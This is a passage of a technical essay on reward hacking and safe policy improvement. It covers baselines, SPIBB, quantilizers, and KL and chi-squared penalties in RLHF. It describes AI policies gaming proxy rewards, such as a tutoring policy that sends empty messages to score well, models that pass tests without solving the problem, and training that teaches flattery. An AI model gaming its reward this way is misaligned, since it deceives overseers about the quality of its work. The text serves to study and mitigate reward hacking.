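If θ is 30 degrees, a change has to gain at least half as much proxy reward as a step of the same size straight along the proxy. The minimum rises to 87 percent at 60 degrees and 98.5 percent at 80 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, no change passes.

A learner that starts inside the solid of possible occupancy measures can at first move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid, for instance when it has stopped taking some action altogether, and has to turn. From there, the true reward can fall while the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues found such a fall in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 runs in small simulated environments. Stopping as soon as the next step failed the test prevented every fall, but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the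 environment. The losses occurred even though the researchers had constructed both rewards and so knew the angle between them. The learner started from random behaviour, so the losses don't show how much it would give up when starting from a good baseline.

Defenders of anchoring can argue that people usually know enough about the reward to improve on the baseline. Few people doubt that collisions are bad, and three such judgements were enough to turn a very bad driver into a decent one in Syed and Schapire's simulator. They can also argue that keeping the baseline isn't always a mistake. The minimax theorem that Syed and Schapire use implies that the guaranteed gain is 0 exactly when the baseline is already optimal for some weighted average of the admitted rewards. With R2 and R4 weighted equally, the baseline and A are both worth 3.5, more than either of the other options. Someone who takes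 both rewards seriously may reasonably consider the baseline a good compromise.

Critics can reply that a set of rewards reflecting our real uncertainty would be much wider than this. The researchers chose the three features, and a real driver also affects noise, pedestrians and other people's journeys. The signs of some features' weights depend on the circumstances, since more speed is good on an empty motorway but bad outside a school. If the set contains a reward and its negative, their average is 0 everywhere, so every baseline is optimal for that average, including the nasty driver. The compromise argument then justifies any existing policy. People who know almost nothing about the true reward also can't justify a small θ, because in 75 dimensions two rewards chosen at random are usually within about 7 degrees of a right angle.

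Both arguments can be right about different tasks, and a planner can largely settle which applies to a particular task by calculating v*. People who disagree about the goal would first list the rewards they can't rule out, including rewards that give either sign to any feature they are unsure about. A linear program can then find the largest gain over the baseline that holds under all of them. This is practical for problems of moderate size. Brown and colleagues solved a similar program with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. If v* is 0, the weights that produce it show which disagreement is blocking improvement, such as the one between R2 and R4 in the table. Defenders would have a strong case if settling a few such disagreements usually made v* large enough to matter.

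The hard part is checking that the set contains the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts evaluate the true reward directly, even if this is expensive. An estimate that is too large makes the learner stop earlier than it needs to, while one that is too small can lead to a result as bad as optimizing the proxy without a limit.

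## What an improvement guarantee certifies when the reward is a proxy

When people can't list every reward that might be the true one, they usually optimize a measurable proxy and rely on a statistical method to keep the new policy no worse than the baseline. The method's guarantee applies to the proxy. Its implications for the true reward depend on how the difference between the two rewards changes when the policy changes.

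### Splitting the true gain in two

Let R be the true reward, R̂ the proxy, and Δ = R̂ − R the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls Δ the reward gap. Since returns add up rewards weighted by occupancy, the true gain over the baseline splits exactly into two parts:

J(π, R) − J(π_B, R) = [ J(π, R̂) − J(π_B, R̂) ] − [ J(π, Δ) − J(π_B, Δ) ]

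The first bracket is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is the growth in the average gap. A gap that is the same everywhere does no harm, just as a speedometer that reads 5 mph too high on every road still shows which of two routes is faster. The gap does harm when the new policy spends more time than the baseline does where the proxy overstates the true reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, bound the second bracket for a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the proxy return rises by at least m, then

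true gain ≥ m − 2H × largest error

where H is the number of tokens and the error is the absolute gap for a single token. The factor is 2H because each policy's occupancies add up to H, so two policies' occupancies can differ by at most 2H in total. For an answer of 200 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the proxy return has to rise by more than 4 before the bound guarantees any true gain. Li and colleagues conclude that raising the proxy safely improves the true objective once the proxy is accurate enough. That's correct, but the bound needs the largest error over every token in every context, and nobody can find that by looking at proxy scores.

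### Caution that fades as the records grow

Suppose a helpdesk scores its staff on how quickly they close tickets. Solving a customer's problem scores 1.0 and has a true value of 1.0. Dismissing the customer with a polite message scores 1.1 but has a true value of only 0.2. Under the baseline policy, staff dismiss 1 percent of customers.

A new policy that dismisses everyone raises the average score from 1.001 to 1.1, a proxy gain of 0.099. But the average gap between the score and the true return grows from 0.009 to 0.9, so the true return falls by 0.792. All the statistical methods in the earlier sections control only the proxy gain.

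SPIBB copies the baseline's handling of rarely recorded actions, so it protects customers only while the records contain few dismissals. With a threshold of 10 and 300 recorded tickets, the records contain about 3 dismissals, and the algorithm keeps dismissing 1 percent of customers. With 3,000 tickets, there are about 30 dismissals and the algorithm dismisses everyone, so collecting more data makes the policy much worse. This change takes more records if scores vary from ticket to ticket.

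The theory behind the algorithm implies the same thing. Laroche and colleagues note that if every count reaches the level their formula requires, a learner can simply optimize the recorded reward and, with high probability, get a return within ζ of the best possible. At the helpdesk, the best policy by the recorded reward is to dismiss everyone. Petrik and colleagues, who assume the reward is known, prove a loss bound that also shrinks to zero as the errors in the transition model do.

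A deployment test needs more records here but reaches the same result. The likelihood ratio for a dismissal is 100, so the weighted scores vary a lot. At 95 percent confidence, a t-test would approve dismissing everyone about half the time with 33,000 test tickets, and about 95 percent of the time with 130,000. The new policy does have a higher average score, so these approvals aren't statistical errors.

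Comparing the policies in every possible transition model doesn't help either. If the next ticket arrives the same way regardless of what happened to the last one, dismissing everyone gains 0.099 in every model. Trust regions only slow the change. At half a percentage point per update, the staff's policy changes to dismissing everyone after about 200 updates. If each update can multiply an action's probability by up to 1.2, the change takes 26 updates.

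Slow learning can protect against a harmful action when that action is very rare. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient, which adjusts a policy little by little in the direction that raises its expected reward. Less probable outputs influence the adjustment less, so wrong rewards for outputs that are improbable at the start barely affect the result. In the helpdesk example, exact policy gradient would take over 9,000 times as long to raise the dismissal rate to 50 percent from one in a million as from 1 percent. But it would reach 50 percent in both cases with enough training.

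One way to improve a policy is to collect its successful runs and imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives what happens when a proxy decides which runs count as successes. In each state, the true advantage of the resulting policy, as a share of what imitating real successes would give, equals a positive factor times the correlation between true and proxy advantages over the baseline's actions. If there are two actions and the true and proxy rewards rank them in opposite orders, the correlation is −1, so imitating the apparent successes does harm. The formula doesn't depend on the number of records, so even unlimited data wouldn't prevent this.

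### Capping the loss instead

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes no action more than ten times as often as the baseline. If the baseline dismisses 1 percent of customers, the quantilizer dismisses at most 10 percent, however many tickets the helpdesk records.

| Policy | Customers dismissed | Proxy return | True return | Loss from dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 1.001 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
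| SPIBB, plentiful data | 100% | 1.100 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 1.010 | 0.920 | 0.080 |

The quantilizer's loss is ten times the baseline's, which the cost bound allows, and a tenth of SPIBB's. The two kinds of guarantee compare as follows.

| | Statistical guarantee (SPIBB, deployment tests) | Cap on likelihood ratios (quantilizer) |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The recorded reward is the true one, and the environment stays the same | Hidden harm is never negative, and the baseline seldom causes it |
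| What it bounds | The shortfall in recorded reward | Expected harm, at 1/q times the baseline's |
| What it promises | A return no more than ζ below the baseline's, with probability 1 − δ | Limited harm, with no promise of improvement |
| What more data do | Shrink ζ and let the policy move further from the baseline | Leave the cap unchanged |

The quantilizer still leaves customers worse off than the staff did. If the helpdesk knew that its scores overstated the staff's true return by 0.009 on average, the best choice under the guarantee Carey analyses would be q = 1, which means copying the staff. A smaller q would help only if the average overstatement were below 0.001.

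The cap reduces the gain when the proxy is right by the same proportion as it reduces the loss when the proxy is wrong. If quick closures really were worth 1.1, SPIBB would gain 0.099 and the quantilizer 0.009, one eleventh as much. Someone who maximizes expected return would therefore prefer both policies to the baseline if the proxy is right with a probability above 8/9, and would prefer the baseline to both if the probability is lower. The cap is useful to people who can't estimate that probability, or who couldn't survive the larger loss.

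The cap's advantage also depends on the baseline rarely doing harm. If the staff dismissed 10 percent of customers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would dismiss every customer. Neither the quantilizer nor SPIBB takes actions that the baseline never takes, so the cap has an advantage only for harmful actions that the baseline takes occasionally. Large datasets eventually make those actions available to SPIBB.

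A planner can use both methods by capping the likelihood ratios and then testing the capped policy. At the helpdesk, this limits the loss to 0.08 and checks that the gain in score isn't luck, but it doesn't show that customers are better off.

### Making the learner doubt its reward

One remedy is to treat the reward as uncertain too. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* aims to minimize the average absolute gap between the proxy and the true reward, over the states and actions the policy visits, by weakening updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong. This measure is stricter than necessary because it also counts a constant gap, which can't distort a comparison between policies. The bigger difficulty is knowing where the proxy is likely to be wrong, since a learner that has seen thousands of consistent closing times has no reason to doubt the score for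 dismissals.

People have to supply that doubt, for instance by comparing pairs of outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that uses these comparisons to correct a proxy and uses a reference policy to guide which behaviour the learner explores. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as comparing it with the policy the proxy favours is informative. The method produced policies better than the reference policy in every environment tested. After the first round of questions, none of the alternative methods outperformed it, and it beat all of them significantly in at least one round in every environment except traffic control.

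In one of these environments, which simulates glucose monitoring, the proxy can instead understate a policy's true gain. The proxy includes financial cost, so it penalizes the policies with the best health outcomes. A deployment test on the proxy could therefore reject a treatment that would leave patients much better off.

Preferences are data too, but they are data about the goal, so collecting more of them can shrink the gap.

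### No loss on any of several objectives

When people disagree with a proxy, they can often name something else that it ought to include. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, let the user list several rewards and require that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy fall no more than ζ below the baseline on any of them:

P( J_k(π) − J_k(π_B) > −ζ for every objective k ) > 1 − δ

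Among the policies that meet the separate requirement for each objective, the user picks one by giving each objective a weight and maximizing the weighted sum. Requiring only that the sum not fall would be simpler, but a gain of 10 on one objective could then offset a loss of 6 on another. With separate requirements, a badly chosen weight can lead the user to miss a better policy but shouldn't make any listed objective much worse.

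The algorithm solves a small linear program in each state. It keeps the budget that Nadjahi and colleagues introduced for departures from the baseline. It also requires the new policy's actions to be at least as good on average as the baseline's for every objective, according to the estimated model. This condition is stricter than the user's requirement because it rules out accepting a small loss in one state for a large gain in another.

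Adding objectives loosens the bound on reward errors only slightly, since the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. The main drawback is that each objective can rule out more improvements, as the competing rewards in the previous section did. Satija and colleagues limit the loss on each objective to εv_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value. They derive this limit from the theorem whose proof Scholl and colleagues later questioned.

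The method was tested on random 10-by-10 grids with pits, where an agent has to reach a goal quickly and stay out of the pits. A run failed if the agent took longer than the baseline or stepped in more pits. Maximizing the weighted sum failed often at every dataset size, from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. More data couldn't help, because some weightings gave one objective no weight. Adding a condition for each objective corrected this omission, but there were still many failures with small datasets and fewer as the data grew. Adding the budget as well, if it was tight enough, made up for the shortage of data and kept failures below the permitted 10 percent at every dataset size.

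The researchers then used hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatments were combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. A second reward subtracted 10 whenever a policy chose a treatment that doctors had used fewer than ten times for patients in the same state. The scores below are estimates from patients held out of the training data.

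| Policy | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, unconstrained | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, constrained | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, unconstrained | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, constrained | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The score of 97.7 is hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, it would mean that almost 99 percent of patients survived, compared with 82 percent under the clinicians. The survival-only policy also treated patients aggressively. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states used to classify patients' conditions. The policy recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, with a large dose in 295, while the constrained policy with equal weights recommended them in 93.

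The constraints prevented harm to either objective, but the weights largely determined how much the policy improved. With survival as the only goal, the constrained policy barely improved on the clinicians. The run with equal weights found a policy that met both constraints and had a much higher survival score, so the constraints didn't force the survival-only run to stay so close to the baseline. Satija and colleagues warn against treating any of these policies as ready for use in intensive care.

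### Constraints on harm that people can recognize

The second reward in the sepsis study is itself a proxy, since a rare treatment isn't necessarily a harmful one. A user who knows which harm to prevent can constrain it directly. In the Seldonian framework, the user chooses a function that scores how bad each recorded outcome is, such as 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Thomas and colleagues point out that the user only has to recognize the harm, and doesn't need to know how often each policy leads to it.

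At the helpdesk, the function could score each dismissal as 1 and every other ticket as 0, with a supervisor reading old tickets to identify the dismissals. The constraint would then require a dismissal rate no higher than the staff's 1 percent, and the policy of dismissing everyone would fail. More records would now help customers by reducing the chance that a policy that dismisses more of them than the staff do passes by luck.

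The decomposition also applies to the measure of harm. If the supervisor counts complaints instead of dismissals, a policy that makes it harder to complain would pass the test while harming more people.

### Testing on audited outcomes

Defenders of improvement guarantees can reply that this is an objection to bad measurements, not to comparing policies with a baseline. If the test uses the outcome that people care about, and somebody checks that outcome independently, the gap is close to zero and the guarantee certifies an improvement in that outcome. The decomposition supports this reply and shows that the measure can even be wrong, as long as it doesn't overstate the new policy's results by more than it overstates the baseline's.

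An audit can also need surprisingly little data. Suppose the helpdesk phones 1,000 past customers at random and finds out what their tickets were truly worth. About 10 of them were dismissed. Each of these has a likelihood ratio of 100 under the new policy and the rest have a ratio of 0, so the estimated true return is 10 × 100 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.06. The staff's true return is 0.992, so the new policy clearly fails. Because only dismissed customers affect the estimate, the helpdesk could phone only them. A few dozen of these calls would be better evidence of the new policy's true return than 130,000 closing times.

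This reply is right wherever such an outcome exists. Somebody must be able to observe the outcome itself, for everyone the policy affects and soon enough to act on it, and the policy must not be able to influence the observer. The baseline must also have taken the relevant actions often enough for an audit to include them. Low blood sugar comes close to meeting these conditions, because a meter can detect it within days. So does everyone's commuting time in the traffic simulator, where a test on that outcome would have rejected the policy that blocked the ramps. In the hormone trial that Kallus and Zhou describe, researchers counted cases of heart disease directly, but this took a long trial.

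Statistical caution is necessary even when the reward is a sound measure of outcomes. Survival is about as sound a measure as medicine has, but the survival-only sepsis policy still recommended unusual treatments based on little evidence. A sound measure removes the second bracket of the decomposition, but the first still requires statistical methods.

The conditions are much harder to meet when the harm takes decades to appear, when it falls on people outside the records, or when the only person who can judge a piece of advice is the one who relied on it. An audit can also miss the people who were hurt most. If dismissed customers cancel their accounts and the helpdesk phones only current customers, phoning more current customers won't reach the ones who left.

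## Whether anchoring restrains reward hacking in language models

A chatbot's advice is often hard to check, so developers usually train language models on a learned proxy for its quality. Many add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which serves as the baseline. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty still restrains reward hacking under strong optimization.

### The KL penalty

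The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses, which gives them the reference model. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. A common assumption is that a response scoring 2 points more than another wins about 88 percent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

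average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is again the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here over the new policy's responses, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If every response the new policy gives is 100 times as likely under that policy as under the reference model, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

Anchoring with a KL penalty resembles safe policy improvement. Keeping the reference model incurs no penalty, so the best policy must exceed the reference model's proxy reward by at least β times the KL divergence between them. The reward model is also trained on the reference model's responses, so it should be most accurate on similar ones. But the guarantee covers only proxy reward, and the formula doesn't show how far the policy can move before the proxy becomes misleading.

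*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. At the helpdesk, where a dismissal scores 0.1 more than a solved problem, this raises the dismissal rate from 1 percent to 2.7 percent when β is 0.1, to 60 percent when β is 0.02, and to 99.6 percent when β is 0.01. Unlike SPIBB's restraint, this one doesn't fade as records accumulate, but it depends heavily on β.

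### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its reference model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

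With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gold score are

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the decline was weaker. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, and Gao and colleagues use this formula. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.25, chosen for illustration, the curve gives these results:

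| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

On the best-of-N curve, the whole gain is lost once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. On the reinforcement-learning curve, this happens at about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to N = 60,000.

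Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The effect on true quality was like stopping training early. That is useful if developers know when to stop, but they can't learn that from the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also report that PPO's built-in limit on each step seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

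KL divergence also means different things for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same result. Part of the difference is that best-of-N sampling, like a quantilizer, limits how much more likely any response can become, in this case to N times its probability under the reference model. With N = 60,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats of KL divergence, a harmful response that the reference model gives one time in a million has at most a 6 percent chance. A policy limited only by a total of 10 nats could give that response about 76 percent of the time.

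The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on the comparisons, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

How much divergence is safe should depend on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they prove that

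true gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 300, the logarithm is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6σ, and allowing more than 6.4 nats can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 17 percent and justify about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The formula is hard to use for setting K, however, because *p* is a stylized quantity that nobody measures.

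Both of these gold-model studies define the gold model's score as correct, so they measure how badly a proxy can go wrong in learning from its labels, but not what happens when human labelers are wrong.

### A huge proxy reward for almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that true quality can also fail to improve at all when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

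Suppose the reference model's responses all get a proxy score of at least 1, and the chance of a score above *t* is 1/t³. The average score is then 1.5. Suppose also that the extreme scores are all errors. A new policy gives responses that score above some threshold slightly more often and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

| Threshold | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the new policy | Average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
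|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 | 0.002 |

The average proxy score is eleven times the reference model's, but true quality has barely changed because nearly all the responses are unchanged. With a high enough threshold, a policy can reach any average score with a divergence as close to zero as we like.

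To add 10 points to the average, a policy needs a chance of about 10/t of scoring *t*. Its KL divergence from the reference model is roughly that chance multiplied by the logarithm of its ratio to the reference model's chance. If the reference model's chance is 1/t³, the logarithm grows much more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* increases. If the scores follow a bell curve, the logarithm grows roughly with the square of *t*, so more extreme scores require a larger divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality indefinitely if the errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit.

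In tests, two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly had light-tailed reward distributions. A search also found token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward while diverging by about 13 nats from its reference model, so a KL penalty would easily discourage it.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. A learner that improves by sampling its own responses would almost certainly never see a response that has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of appearing. Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a cap would teach a trading program to ignore very large gains and losses.

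Kwa and colleagues think the curves fall, despite the light tails, because errors and true quality aren't independent. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, so selecting for high scores eventually favours answers that are too long. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked so far.

### Staying close to an imitation

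A different objection is that the reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour developers may trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this model and still do things that those people never would.

Suppose human teachers never insult a student. Limited data can't rule out insults, so an imitator trained on it gives them a probability of 0.001. A policy that insults students with the same probability can then have a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, while its divergence from the teachers is infinite.

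Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another under which people behave the same way until some event that has never happened, and then pursue a near-maximal reward. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well. The second program is longer only because it must also describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. If this takes 40 extra bits, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of the first. Once the event happens, a policy can switch to pursuing the reward, and its total KL divergence from the imitator from then on will be at most about 40 bits, or 28 nats.

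More human data barely help, because they rule out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They don't reject KL as the measure, because limiting the total share of probability that a policy can move would be worse. Under that limit, the learner would move as much probability as allowed to the reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfect imitator.

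In the experiment, the language model Mixtral simulated a student, and a policy trained from the same model acted as the teacher. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the reward. The teacher had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, instead of a penalty.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so a silent conversation reliably received half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used most of the allowed divergence from the imitator. After that, the imitator also predicted more silence, so further empty messages added very little divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7 percent.

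Ten nats is enough to make something about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. That is plausible, but it's a guess, and Mixtral imitates all kinds of text, not just trusted teachers. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. It does show that a per-token limit can be misleading, since 0.05 nats per token sounds strict but adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens.

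One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If one of those hypotheses is correct, any policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

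### Penalizing the likelihood ratio more heavily

KL divergence permits these exploits partly because it averages only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If the reference model gives a response one time in a million, a policy that gives it 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the reference model has a KL divergence of about 0.08 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

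Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this measure suits a learned reward. Let C be the policy's average likelihood ratio and ε the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference model's responses. Then

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √C × ε

If ε is 0.1 and C is 25, the average error is at most 0.5. KL divergence gives no such bound, because C can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a related bound for any proxy that correlates with the true reward on the baseline's behaviour. In their small RLHF experiment, a chi-squared penalty did better than a KL penalty.

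Suppose a reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one 49 percent of the time. It also gives two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each 0.5 percent of the time. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse them.

| Policy | Decent response | Worthless response rated as excellent | True return |
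|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalties, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With β at 0.1, the KL policy performs worse than its reference model, which is reward hacking. Doubling β recovers most of the lost performance, so much of the difference here arises because a KL penalty is easier to set too low. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complex case in which no value of β makes the KL method work well.

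Their algorithm, χPO, uses both penalties. It changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons directly and has the KL penalty built in. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, its shortfall against any chosen policy is at most a constant times

V × exp(2R) × √( C × log(|Π|/δ) / n )

C now refers to the chosen policy, *n* is the number of comparisons, R is the range of the true reward, V is the range of the rewards that the candidate policies imply, and |Π| is the number of candidates. C is 1 for the reference model, so this guarantees safe policy improvement, with slack that shrinks as *n* grows.

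The bound is very loose at realistic sizes. If R is 5 and V is 10, it falls below the whole range of the reward only after about 2 billion comparisons, even with the constant and the logarithm both set to 1. The theorem also assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to correct ones, χPO will train the model to flatter.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same penalty when a trained model answers a prompt. They first prove a limit on how well any method can do. If ε is 0.1 and a better policy has a C of 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with that error for which every method falls at least 0.1 short of the better policy. Best-of-N sampling can come close to this limit under strict conditions, but it gets worse once N is too large.

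One alternative to best-of-N sampling draws N responses and accepts one at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. An extreme score therefore helps a response much less than it does in best-of-N sampling, which always picks the highest-scoring response. Drawing more responses provably doesn't make this method worse, as long as the parameter β is fixed. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall.

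### Reward models with error bars

The chi-squared penalty treats all equally unusual responses alike, although the reward estimates may be much more certain for some than for others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute a confidence interval for each response's reward and pick the response with the highest lower limit. If one answer scores 8 ± 1 and another 9 ± 4, this pessimistic best-of-N picks the first because its lower limit is 7, while the second's is 5. The expected shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons if the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

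Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use intervals during training. They modify GRPO, a method that scores a group of responses to the same prompt and rewards each one by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and pulls the average up to 9. GRPO then discourages the good answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the long one (+1.66). The modified version gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

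Pan and colleagues' intervals cover the true reward at the stated rate only if new responses resemble those used for calibration. A strongly optimized policy moves away from those responses, so the intervals are least reliable where they matter most. They also keep a KL penalty, which may help.

### What developers do now

Recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Some early RLHF work adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target. The standard form of GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, combines a KL penalty with PPO's clipping. DAPO, an open 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, drops the penalty. Its designers argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

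DAPO's choice to train without an anchor is easier to defend because its reward comes from a rule that checks final answers to mathematics problems. That reward is close to the true one for the task, so an anchor mostly slows learning. The argument is weaker for programming tasks, where a model may find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, and weaker still for advice that people judge by how good it sounds.

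None of these studies makes the comparison needed to settle whether the anchor's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For that, researchers would have to train copies of one large model on the same reward with no penalty, with a KL penalty, with a chi-squared penalty and with early stopping alone. They would tune each method equally carefully, and people who hadn't labelled the training data would judge the results at equal proxy scores. Gao and colleagues came closest when they varied the KL penalty, but their policy had only 1.2 billion parameters and they used another reward model to judge the results.

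Judges comparing the models would also have to look for rare failures, because average quality hardly changes if one response in 10,000 is dangerous. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such failure, they would need to read about 30,000 responses from each model.

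## Which baseline to use, and what happens when it moves

A guarantee of doing no worse than a baseline is of little use if the baseline is bad. In RLHF, the baseline is the model that training starts from, which is convenient but not obviously the best choice. Someone choosing a baseline deliberately would consider how well it performs, how much harm it does and how much they know about it.

### Four candidates

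The usual baselines are human demonstrators, the policy already in use, doing nothing, and the last checkpoint (the most recently saved copy of a model in training).

| Baseline | How good it is | How safe it is | How well people know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | Competent, but no better than people | Seldom do things that people recognize as wrong | Many recorded actions, but no exact probabilities |
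| Deployed policy | Good enough that nobody has replaced it | Common failures have shown up, slow ones perhaps not | Real outcomes, and exact probabilities if it is a program |
| Doing nothing | Usually achieves nothing | Safe for a parked car, but not for a moving one | Easy to predict only if nobody relies on the machine |
| Last checkpoint | Usually the best on the proxy | May already exploit the proxy | Exact probabilities, but few real outcomes |

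The blog post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human demonstrators. Teachers may forget to penalize some failures when they write a reward, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the demonstrators do little harm that the reward misses. This is plausible for mistakes that people notice. But a doctor who prescribes antibiotics too often may not know it's a mistake, in which case a reward she writes won't penalize it.

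The deployed policy is usually the safest baseline if its results are acceptable, because people have seen those results. The last checkpoint is the weakest baseline, because its main advantage is a high score on the proxy that people have reason to doubt.

### When the baseline is dangerous

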